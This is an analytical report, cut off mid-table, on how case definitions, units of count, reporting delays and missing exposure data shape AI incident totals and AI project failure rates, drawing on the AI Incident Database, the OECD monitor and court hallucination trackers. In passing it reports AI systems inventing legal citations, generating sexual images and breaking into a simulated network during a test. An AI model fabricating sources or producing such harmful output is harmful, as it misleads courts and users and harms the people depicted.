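# How definitions of failure, harm and success shape statistics on AI incidents and AI projects

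## What a failure rate or an incident count is made of

Statistics on AI incidents and AI projects are meant to measure how often AI systems do harm and how often organisations that try AI get nothing from it. Three widely circulated claims are that AI incidents reached 362 in 2025, that 95% of generative AI pilots (limited trials of an AI tool inside an organisation) fail, and that 80% of AI projects fail. The 362 is a count of entries in a public database, with no total to divide it by. The other two figures are percentages, and to calculate them, someone had to decide what counted as a pilot or a project and what counted as failure.

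All three are headline figures, meaning single numbers that people quote without the method behind them. Such a figure depends on a few decisions, which are much the same whether it counts injuries or wasted budgets.

### Where the figures come from

Incident databases collect accounts of particular events. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its figure of 362 from the AI Incident Database, a public archive whose human editors review reports that outsiders submit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to sort news stories in many languages. Both databases are limited to what somebody has published or volunteered. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts this limit with the fuller data that developers can collect on their own systems.

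Business surveys ask managers about their own organisations. McKinsey, a consultancy, publishes one every year. *Accountable Acceleration* (2025) is the joint work of Wharton Human-AI Research, a university research group, and GBK Collective, a marketing consultancy. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) draws on usage data from the company's own business customers. The 95% figure comes from a project at MIT. In *The GenAI Divide* (2025), Challapally, Pease and colleagues combined interviews, a survey and public accounts of AI initiatives. Some of these organisations sell AI or advice about it, which does not make their numbers wrong but is a reason to check the questionnaire.

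Harm taxonomies sort incidents into fixed categories by cause or type of harm. Any claim about which harms are most common depends on the taxonomy used, although the taxonomy adds no incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates tangible from intangible harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository has seven risk domains and 24 subdomains, while the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy classifies the technical reasons a system misbehaved.

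### The choices behind a figure

The case definition is the written rule that decides whether an event counts. Editors of the AI Incident Database accept any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which counts as a near harm. The OECD uses "incident" only for events that led to harm and "hazard" for events that plausibly could. On a plain reading, the red-light case is an incident in the AI Incident Database but a hazard under the OECD's definition. Surveys also have to define "failure", which can mean that a project overran its budget, never left the trial stage, or worked well but produced no measurable financial return.

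Some definitions add a severity threshold. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a law for developers of the most advanced models, set the threshold at death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage. A single wrongful arrest after a faulty face-recognition match fits the AI Incident Database's definition but would not count under a threshold like New York's.

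The unit of count is what one entry stands for: an event, a cluster of news stories, a victim, a conversation, a project or a company. The choice of unit can change a total by orders of magnitude. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues describe the tension between entering the whole affair once and entering it once per family, and they add that nobody can say with confidence when it began or ended. Popular chatbots raise a similar difficulty, since even a small chance of a harmful answer produces thousands of near-identical events across millions of users. Sidhu and colleagues still consider it an open problem whether repeats of one failure make one incident or many. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children,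 states in its limitations section that its counts should be read as reported incidents, not distinct failures.

A yearly total also needs a time window, and events are often recorded some time after they happen. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found a mean delay of 170 days between event and report for driverless-car incidents. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. A total for last year can therefore be nearly complete for one kind of harm and well short for another, and Stanford HAI notes that the counts for past years keep changing. The time window also affects failure rates for pilot projects. A tool with no visible return after six months may have one after eighteen, but a survey at six months will count it as a failure.

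Failure rates and incident counts also depend on who reports. Every case in the study of children came from a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none from a child's own account. A survey of executives has a similar gap, because the people who use the tool all day may judge it quite differently from those who paid for it.

The last choice is the denominator, the total by which a count is divided so that it can be compared with others. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency* illustrates the need for one with 1,000 cases of flu in Ashland, New Hampshire, and 100,000 in New York City. Ashland has only about 2,000 residents, so half the town would be ill, compared with little more than 1% of New York. Incident databases have no denominator. Surveys have one, but the failure percentage depends on whether it includes every company that looked at a tool or only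 those that tried it.

### How harm turns into a recorded count

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a raw incident count mixes three factors: how much people use AI systems, how often a given amount of use does harm, and how likely a harmful event is to come to notice and reach the record. They put the argument in words. Written as a product, it looks like this:

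**recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harmful events that enter the record and fit the definition**

Exposure is the amount of AI use in which something could have gone wrong. Mengesha and colleagues define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". It might be miles driven for a car or conversations held for a chatbot. For most kinds of AI harm, nobody outside the companies has this number, and sometimes the companies don't have it either.

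The recorded share is just as hard to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters. Somebody has to be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick the report up, and the report must fit the database's scope. If each filter let through 70% of cases, only about 12% would pass all six. The losses are also uneven. A chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral in the United States will very probably become an entry. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably will not, because the harm is spread across many people and no single victim has the means to pursue it.

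Drug regulators have had this problem for years. The US regulator, the FDA, collects reports of side effects but warns that it does not receive a report for every event. Publicity and a drug's time on the market influence who reports. Partly for these reasons, the agency tells users not to use its database to calculate the incidence of side effects.

The formula simplifies by assuming that each recorded event is a real harm and produces exactly one entry. But databases contain duplicates, allegations that may turn out to be wrong, and composite narratives, which are entries based on coverage of a general problem rather than one event. A fuller version would add a term for false entries and another for the number of entries per event. The three factors are still enough to show how badly a count can mislead.

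In an invented example, a chatbot's use triples in a year while its developer makes it safer. Journalists also take more interest in it, so a larger share of the harm is recorded.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (exposure) | 1 million | 3 million | × 3 |
| Harmful events per million uses | 100 | 50 | × 0.5 |
| Harmful events that occur | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
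| Share that enters the record | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Recorded events | 5 | 15 | × 3 |

The recorded count triples from 5 to 15, while real harm rises by half, from 100 events to 150, and the risk per use halves. Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot wants to know the risk per use, while a health ministry planning crisis services needs to know the total number of events, which has risen even though each use is safer. Neither can learn this from the recorded counts, which would also have tripled if use and reporting had stayed flat and the chatbot had become three times as dangerous.

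Mengesha and colleagues sort the trouble with raw counts into four problems and attach a remedy to each:

1. AI harms are complex and the field has no standard way to define them, so two analysts can open the same database and count different things. The remedy is a fixed form of question: among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many of these harms occur per period?
2. A count does not distinguish AI systems that have become more harmful from AI systems that more people use. Analysts should estimate harm and exposure separately.
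3. It is easy to mistake sparse or missing data for an absence of harm. Mengesha and colleagues grade the evidence, and where it cannot support even a rough estimate they decline to give one.
4. Absolute totals are sensitive to reporting bias and uncertainty. Comparing two periods helps, because a bias that stays constant cancels out.

The remedy for the fourth problem works only if the recorded share stays stable. If that share had stayed at 5% in the invented example, the count would have risen by half, from 5 to 7.5, matching the rise in real harm. But the share doubled, which made the trend as misleading as the totals. Mengesha and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the biases are stable and the way of measuring is fixed. Reporting on AI has probably not been stable over the past few years, given how much more attention the subject now gets.

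Abraham and colleagues describe the same three factors. They expect that, without a lot of added context, incident reports will lead people to think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is becoming more common. The two papers share several authors, so this is not quite independent support. One of the shared authors, Sean McGregor, helped create the AI Incident Database, so the warning about raw counts comes partly from someone with good reason to want people to use them.

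Despite the warning, *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) treats the rise in the database's totals, from 149 for 2023 to 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, as a sign of a widening gap between the pace of deployment and the capacity to make AI safe. It lists the totals under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm", and documented harm did accelerate. The gap may well exist too, but the totals would look the same if deployment and press coverage had grown and safety had kept up.

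### Counts, rates, shares and forecasts

A count is a number of events, such as the 362. A rate divides the number of events by a population or an amount of exposure over a stated period, such as crashes per million miles driven in a given year. In Virginia Tech's epidemiology textbook, a rate must include a frequency, a population size and a period.

A share, or proportion, is the part of a whole that meets some condition, so it can never exceed 100%. In ordinary speech, people often call a proportion a rate. EUPATI, a European programme that trains patients in medical research, gives the example of the "smoking rate", which is really a proportion because the smokers are a subset of the adults in the denominator. The "failure rate" of AI pilots is also a proportion. It includes no measure of time, so it doesn't show how quickly pilots fail or whether more of them are failing than before.

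The number of incidents can also rise while the share of organisations reporting them stays the same. The AI Incident Database's yearly total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, but in the survey that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both years. These figures are compatible because the database records public events of every kind, while the survey covers what business leaders report about their own organisations. The 8% also counts each organisation once, however many incidents it had. Among the organisations that did report incidents, the proportion with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

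Estimates tend to turn into forecasts as people repeat them. The 80% failure rate is an estimate that RAND, a US research institute, cited in an interview study of why AI projects fail. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* correctly presents it as research that RAND cited, but in Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* the projects "will fail". In the headline of TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?*, most of them fail within 12 months, a deadline that is not in the estimate.

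McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) allows a check on a forecast made by survey respondents. In the previous year's survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the coming year. In the new survey, only about half that share report that it did, while 39% of respondents expect cuts in the year ahead.

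## The AI Incident Database and its yearly count

The 362 incidents that Stanford HAI reports for 2025 come from the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020. Its founders modelled it on aviation, where investigators archive accidents and dangerous near-accidents so that the industry can learn from them. AI lacks aviation's clear definitions of these events, so the database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* describes its criteria as adaptive. Editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules.

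*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules, which date from October 1, 2026. The short definition of an incident, an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, has barely changed since 2022. Editors made the entries behind the yearly count of 362 under earlier guidance, before most of the detailed rules were written.

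### From submission to incident number

A submission starts with a document, usually a news story. An editor files it as a report, keeping the source's own title, author and date, and then decides whether it supports an incident. Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, or a series of events that someone can trace?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model?
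3. Did the system help to produce the harm?
4. Was there harm or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The third question editors ask is whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not have malfunctioned or been the main cause. A scam that uses a deepfake counts even if the software did what its makers intended. A leak of employee data through poor access controls does not count, even if the company collected the data for an AI programme, because no AI component caused the leak.

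An event counts as a "near harm" only if something outside the system prevented the injury or loss. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The yearly total can therefore include one malfunction and leave out another that was equally dangerous.

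The threshold for harm is fairly low. A corrected court filing, an unjustified account suspension or a narrowly avoided collision may qualify. A chatbot outage that thousands of users report qualifies only if it has consequences beyond inconvenience, such as interrupting emergency care.

The count also includes alleged incidents, because editors record what sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. Many titles therefore contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify or remove the entry, so past totals can fall as well as rise.

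Each qualifying event gets one incident number, and every later source about it goes under that number, so a lawsuit, a recall or a regulator's findings do not normally create a second incident. The AI Incident Database has 45 reports under number 1375, which concerns the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the police after ChatGPT conversations about gun violence had triggered an automatic flag. The third question is hard to answer in this case because the software reportedly did flag the chats, and it was the company that decided not to call the police.

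In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports in the whole database, or about four reports per incident. A yearly count of reports would be several times as high as a count of incidents and would rise whenever an incident attracted more coverage.

Campaigns are an exception to the rule of one number per event. Editors may enter a disinformation campaign as one incident and also give a separate number to an episode within it, if that episode has its own date, victim or consequence. Paeth and colleagues cite a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, which has its own entry alongside entries for wider Russian operations. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to create a separate record for every post or image, but some overlap between records is intended.

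### Issues and variants

The database originally had only one category, and by 2022 it had a backlog of reports that did not fit. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed a second category, the issue, for an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". They borrowed the idea from computer security, where experts record software weaknesses separately from the attacks that exploit them.

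McGregor and colleagues gave examples in the blog post announcing the change. One news story described a Chinese AI "prosecutor" said to press charges with 97% accuracy. Another reported that small changes to street signs could fool machine-learning systems. Neither counted as an incident, because the first story described no harmful event and nobody had yet exploited the weakness in the second. The category corresponds roughly to the OECD's "hazard", and Paeth and colleagues planned to align the two.

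Whether a case counts as an incident can depend on how the harm is framed. The editors had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. They classed the system as an issue until someone could document a misidentification, so it stays in the database but adds nothing to the yearly count of incidents. They acknowledged that the system's mere existence could be seen as harming Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. Under that reading the reports might already describe an incident, although the editors doubted that removing the software would remove the harm.

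The second new category, the variant, covers repeated incidents. If every misidentification at those checkpoints became public, editors would have to decide whether each one needed its own entry. Each new entry takes time to write and creates more classification work. The editors also expected generative AI to make the curve of incidents "become vertical". They therefore defined a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. Under their proposed numbering, a variant takes the original incident's number plus a suffix, so a count of incident numbers leaves it out.

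The current wording is slightly looser, requiring "substantially similar" causes, but it still requires the same system. Editors may also record an event as a full incident when listing it as a variant would hide a distinct actor, place or response. That discretion probably improves the records, but it also makes the count depend on judgements on which careful editors could disagree.

### The series in the AI Index

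Stanford HAI's series begins in 2012, eight years before the database opened, so it must sort incidents by when they happened rather than when editors entered them. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event if they can establish it. Otherwise, editors use, in order of preference, the date when harm first occurred, the date of the earliest event in a series, the date of a lawsuit or investigation, or the publication date of a news story.

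According to Stanford HAI, the yearly total stayed under 100 until 2022. It reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. In the previous edition of the Index, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) put the 2024 total 56.4% above the 2023 total, which implies about 149 for 2023 (233 divided by 1.564).

| Year | Incidents | Increase on previous year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 149 | | |
| 2024 | 233 | 84 | 56.4% |
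| 2025 | 362 | 129 | 55.4% |

The total grew to about 2.4 times its original size over the two years. At that pace it would double roughly every 19 months, though two intervals are too few to establish a steady rate.

Stanford HAI notes that human review produces better records than automated collection but is slow. It also cautions that the database's coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible incidents, and that less accessible regions may be underrepresented. Atherton and McGregor add that wealthy countries and prominent companies are probably overrepresented, while harms inside private organisations or in routine administration may go unrecorded.

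The totals for past years also change, as Stanford HAI notes in a footnote. In the December 2022 blog post, McGregor and colleagues reported that they had more than doubled the number of incidents in the database that year, and their chart ended slightly above 400, so they must have added more than 200 entries during 2022. The Index shows fewer than 100 incidents for every year before 2022 and about 149 for 2023. Unless 2022 had far more incidents than the years on either side of it, many of those additions concerned events from earlier years.

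The 2025 and 2026 editions of the Index both give 233 incidents for 2024, which is odd given all this revision. Additions and removals may have cancelled out, but more likely Stanford HAI carried the older figure forward. That would make the comparison with 362 for 2025 fairer in one respect, since both years would have had about the same time to collect late reports. But 233 would then no longer be the database's total for 2024, and anyone who downloaded the data again would calculate a different growth rate. If late reports had raised the 2024 total by a tenth, to 256, while 2025 stayed at 362, growth would be 41% instead of 55%.

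Changes to the rules, as well as deletions and late additions, make the yearly count unstable. Mengesha and colleagues allow comparisons between years only if the method of measurement stays the same. The 2026 total will combine nine months of entries made under the earlier guidance with three months made under the new version, which does not require editors to review old records. Counts for individual companies are even less stable, because they can change whenever editors merge two records for the same organisation.

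### A change of source under the same title

Earlier editions of the AI Index took their incident figures from a different collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). AIAAIC covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. Paeth and colleagues describe it as collecting similar public reports by different methods. AIAAIC can include a public dispute over a system before anyone identifies a harmful event. The AI Incident Database would normally classify the same dispute as an "issue" rather than an incident.

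Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* uses the Index's figures for 2012 to 2024, which come from the AI Incident Database, but its title still includes "controversies", a label from before the change of source. One of the two notable incidents named under the title is the use of AI by US prisons to monitor inmates' phone calls. Unless the monitoring harmed a specific person, an editor applying the five questions would have reason to classify it as an issue rather than an incident.

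Combining early years from an old edition of the Index with later years from a new one would therefore join two series with different case definitions. Any jump or dip where they meet could come from the switch alone. Stanford HAI says it chose the current database for its "reliability and stable incident records", which is a reasonable basis for choosing a source but does not make the current figures comparable with those in the older editions.

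### Court filings with invented citations

Court filings are a good test of what counts as one incident, because judges leave a public record when they catch an invented citation. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 after they relied on cases that ChatGPT made up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has collected court decisions about AI hallucinations since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put his total at 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgement call. He does not try to cover every fake citation,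 and the database omits filings whose invented material the judge did not notice.

Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an invented citation becomes an incident when it enters a consequential legal process, for example in a brief submitted to a court. A private draft that somebody corrects in time is normally only a product error or an issue. Their sample title for an incident refers to an emergency bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. On a plain reading of the rules, nearly every decision in Charlotin's collection describes at least one event that qualifies as an incident.

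Few of them would fit the variant category, because it requires the same AI system and courts seldom learn which one the party used. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, examined the 587 US entries in Charlotin's collection that involved a lawyer. The field for the tool read "Implied" in 321 of them and "Unidentified" in another 145, which together make up 79% of the entries. When the system is unknown, Atherton and McGregor advise editors to link the incidents as related rather than treat one as a variant of another.

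How much this would change the 2025 total depends on the number of decisions from that year. Robert gives Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 as 462, 435, 376 and, for the unfinished fourth quarter, 117. These add up to 1,390 and leave 944 decisions from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, so about 70 were older. If that older group has not grown much since, about 870 of the 944 date from 2025.

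The total could rise much further if each invented citation counted as an incident. Macintosh Zheng (2026) found 211 non-existent cases in 111 Canadian decisions, an average of 1.9 per decision. At that rate, 870 decisions would contain about 1,650 invented cases. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were invented.

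| What becomes an incident, in addition to the 362 | Entries added for 2025 | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 362 |
| Each US court decision | 524 | 886 |
| Each court decision worldwide | about 870 | about 1,230 |
| Each invented case in those decisions worldwide | about 1,650 | about 2,010 |
| Each invented citation in scientific papers | 146,932 | 147,294 |

The US figure comes from Langham (2026), who broke down Charlotin's data by year. All the totals involving court decisions are slightly too high because some of these filings are already in the AI Incident Database and are counted twice. The two collections also date cases differently. Charlotin lists *Mata* under the date of the ruling, whereas Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the filing date, so a brief filed in December may fall in different years in the two collections.

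The last row goes well beyond what the editors' rules allow. The editors classify a study that reports a pattern without identifying particular events as an issue rather than an incident, so Yin's 146,932 citations would add nothing to the yearly count. The rows for court decisions are much closer to what the rules allow. Most of those cases are probably missing because submissions and editors' time are limited, more than because of the definition.

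Langham gives 37 US decisions for 2024 and 524 for 2025. Adding them to the database's totals would give 270 incidents in 2024 and 886 in 2025, and would also raise the growth rate from 55% in the published series to 228%. A single kind of mistake in court filings, made by lawyers and by people representing themselves, would account for most of that growth.

Specialists get different answers even when they count the same thing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared Charlotin's US cases with the decisions that Lexis and Westlaw, the two main legal research services, mark with a warning about suspect citations. All the figures are from the start of June 2026.

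| Collection | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The highest count for federal courts is only about 12% above the lowest, while the highest count for state courts is more than double the lowest. This looks more like uneven coverage of state courts than the effect of any slight differences in the three collections' definitions, which should affect both kinds of court. Charlotin says his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to obtain there.

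His collection also shows the effect of late additions. The number of decisions dated before 2026 grew from 712 at the end of December 2025 to 944 eleven months later, an increase of about a third. Such additions make the most recent trend uncertain. The fall from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third may be real, and Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. But there has been less time to add cases from the third quarter, and 23% more would bring it level with the present figure for the first. In July, Langham had used the same collection to describe a rapid acceleration.

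None of these numbers measures the risk that a filing contains an invented citation, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Charlotin's impression is that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, given how many documents courts receive, but his collection can only include the fakes that somebody caught.

### Learning from cases and measuring rates

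Paeth and colleagues write that the database is meant to make incidents like those it records less likely. The editors do not defend their yearly total as a measure of risk. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers that the database is not a complete census of AI harm, and ask them not to compare the safety of systems by their incident counts without a defensible figure for exposure.

Their reply answers much of the criticism about missing cases. A lawyer can learn most of what they need to avoid the mistake in *Mata* from a few well-documented examples, and the eight-hundredth adds little. An editor may do more good by documenting an unfamiliar kind of failure. Paeth and colleagues distinguish between a selective database and one required to record every instance of harm, and theirs is selective. Selectivity suits prevention, but it means the yearly total partly reflects what editors found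 worth recording.

But prevention also requires some idea of how often failures happen. A regulator that can fund only one inspection programme needs to know which failures keep recurring, and it can't learn that from a few instructive cases. Variants were meant partly to address this problem by letting editors collect many repetitions under one incident number with little effort.

In explaining why they built the database, its organisers point out that deaths in air travel, adjusted for the miles passengers flew, have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Records of past crashes helped engineers make aircraft safer, but showing that improvement also required data on how far passengers flew.

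## The OECD monitor and its monthly count

The AI Index reports the AI Incident Database's yearly count alongside a monthly count from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which Stanford HAI describes as casting a wider net. The monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. January alone exceeded the AI Incident Database's 362 incidents for all of 2025. At the average pace, the monitor would add about 3,900 incidents in a year, nearly eleven times the database's 2025 total.

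### What the OECD counts as an incident

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's case definition. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which developing or using an AI system, or a malfunction in one, "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
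- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard has not caused any of these harms but "could plausibly lead to" one. Near misses are hazards.

The four kinds of harm are broader than their wording suggests. Health includes mental health. Hate speech, misinformation and damage to a person's reputation count as violations of rights, and financial losses count as harm to property. Harm from deliberate misuse is included, as is harm during development, such as training a model on copyrighted text without permission.

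Perset and Aranda do not say how long the chain from an AI system to an "indirect" harm can be. An annex contrasts direct impact on individuals with indirect impact on groups, society, the environment or the public interest, but does not say how much the AI system must contribute. The editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system, and the OECD definition has no such test.

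In practice, "indirectly" has a broad meaning in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. One entry from December 2026 concerns data centres in the United States that displaced farmland, polluted water and raised farmers' energy costs. The entry counts as an incident even though the harm came from the buildings and power supply that AI requires, rather than from a decision made by a chatbot or algorithm.

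### From news article to entry

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process that has been in use since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD retrieves only events with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition".
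2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models then classify each article separately, and the most common label wins. If an event starts as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
4. A third model, o3-mini, reads three articles from prominent outlets. It writes a title and summary and adds labels for the type of harm, severity, country, industry and people affected.
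5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, the event becomes a new entry.

The process runs daily on events that are one to four days old. The OECD warns that articles published after those four days are likely to become a separate event. Coverage of a lawsuit or an investigation months later can therefore add the same incident to the count again, although step 5 should catch some of these repeats. The models write the summary and labels only when the entry first appears, and the OECD does not verify the news stories behind them.

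The monitor's monthly counts also follow when incidents made the news more closely than when the harm happened. One entry for December 1, 2026 concerns South Korean parole records whose personal details had been exposed online for over a year. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the monitor with two other databases and compared the date of each record with the date the harm began. Where they knew both dates, the median gap was 117 days, so many of the 435 incidents counted for January 2026 may have begun in 2025.

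The OECD gives two figures for the monitor's output on the same page, about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The higher figure fits recent growth better. The OECD listed about 18,935 entries when the newest was from November 10, 2026, and about 19,533 when the newest was from December 1, an increase of about 28 a day.

These totals include hazards, which Stanford HAI filtered out of its monthly series. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards on the monitor, so incidents made up 63% of the entries. If that share still holds, the recent pace works out to roughly 540 incidents a month, well above the January peak, though some of the new entries may concern earlier months.

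Changes in method make the monthly counts harder to compare over time. Before November 2024, the OECD used older machine-learning techniques to classify the news. It is now reclassifying the earlier entries with the current method, so monthly totals from before the switch can change. Stanford HAI's chart runs from 2020 to January 2026, which covers both methods. Unless the OECD had finished reclassifying when Stanford HAI took the data, some of the rise could come from the new classifier.

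The process has apparently changed again since the OECD described it. Two categories, "complementary information" and "beneficial use", appear in notes on recent entries but not in the published method. If the software now sets aside follow-up stories as complementary information, it may produce fewer duplicates. That would improve the data but make recent months less comparable with earlier ones.

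### How one month can exceed a whole year

Four possible reasons for the gap are that the OECD defines incidents differently, covers more languages, counts some events more than once and includes composite narratives. The best evidence on the last two comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who needed a list of distinct incidents to study whether companies warn investors about the kinds of AI harm they later cause. They took records from the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, the collection that earlier editions of the AI Index used.

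A language model checked whether each OECD entry described harm that had occurred and whether AI had contributed, then grouped records of the same incident. This produced 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. The table compares these counts with Mengesha and colleagues' totals from a few months earlier.

| Collection | What the total includes | Total |
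|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, spring 2026 | Incidents and hazards | 14,530 |
| OECD monitor, spring 2026 | Incidents only | 9,218 |
| AI Incident Database, spring 2026 | Incidents, including near harms | 1,460 |
| OECD monitor, September 2026 | Incidents left after screening and merging, without those in the other two databases | 6,129 |
| AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, September 2026 | Incidents in either database | 2,872 |

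The monitor had 9,218 incidents in the spring and kept growing, so the cleaning, which left 6,129, probably removed more than a third of its entries. Some of those removed were valid records of incidents that the other databases also had, so this share is not an error rate. The remaining total is about four times the AI Incident Database's spring total and more than twice the combined total of the two human-edited collections. Duplicates and doubtful entries therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

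Even the figure of 6,129 is probably too high. Allmendinger and colleagues told the model to keep records apart in uncertain cases, because a wrong merge would erase an incident and they considered a duplicate the lesser error. They also told it to keep articles about general trends separate from the events they mention, so a composite narrative that reports real harm could remain in the count as its own incident.

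Of the 20 newest entries on the monitor on December 1, 2026, 12 are incidents. Three of those describe general problems: the data centres on farmland, criminals' use of AI to exploit minors, and a series of AI-assisted attacks on American government networks. A breach of Canadian government networks appears to count twice, once in its own entry and once in an entry that combines it with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in Britain. Another entry is New Mexico's lawsuit over sexual images made by the chatbot Grok. Editors of the AI Incident Database would normally file the lawsuit under the original incident. Removing the three general entries, the duplicate and the lawsuit leaves seven incidents. The sample is far too small to correct the monthly total, but it shows how easily the total can include the same harm twice.

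The problem can be much worse within a single topic. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues reduced 77 matching entries on the monitor to three individual cases.

The effect of the different definitions is harder to measure because the OECD's is narrower than the AI Incident Database's in some ways and broader in others. It excludes near misses, and if Stanford HAI had included hazards in their usual proportion, the January figure would have been about 690 instead of 435. But the OECD's definition also covers indirect harms and continuing circumstances that the AI Incident Database might class as issues or reject. Measuring the net effect would require applying both sets of rules to the same sample of news stories. Allmendinger and colleagues did not do this, since they screened only the OECD entries for actual harm.

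None of these studies measures the effect of language. Five of the twelve recent incidents took place in South Korea, Egypt or Romania, and an English-speaking volunteer could easily have missed them. Editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) say that reporting from outside the English-speaking world matters a great deal for scams, which often exploit a locally known person or institution. Stanford HAI's chart covers all languages, though it could have used the monitor's language filter to produce an English-only series for comparison.

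A fifth reason, which may matter more than the others, is that the AI Incident Database depends on people to send in reports. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions since its launch, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. The OECD's software processes about 1,000 AI-related events a day, so it covers more in six days than volunteers had submitted in more than five years. Even with identical definitions and no duplicates, the monitor would almost certainly have the higher count.

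### Six hundred incidents or 57

For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database on August 1, 2024. The monitor returned 600 incidents that affected workers, while Ledford assembled 57 from the database.

The monitor's software labels each entry with the groups affected, and Ledford got the 600 by selecting the label "workers". The AI Incident Database had no equivalent label, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched their news reports for seven terms, including "hiring", "firing" and "worker death". The search matched 126 incidents. Ledford then read the matching reports and kept an incident only if AI had already contributed to harm or risk for workers in the workplace. The exclusions included leadership disputes at AI companies, errors in unemployment benefits and most deepfakes.

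| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
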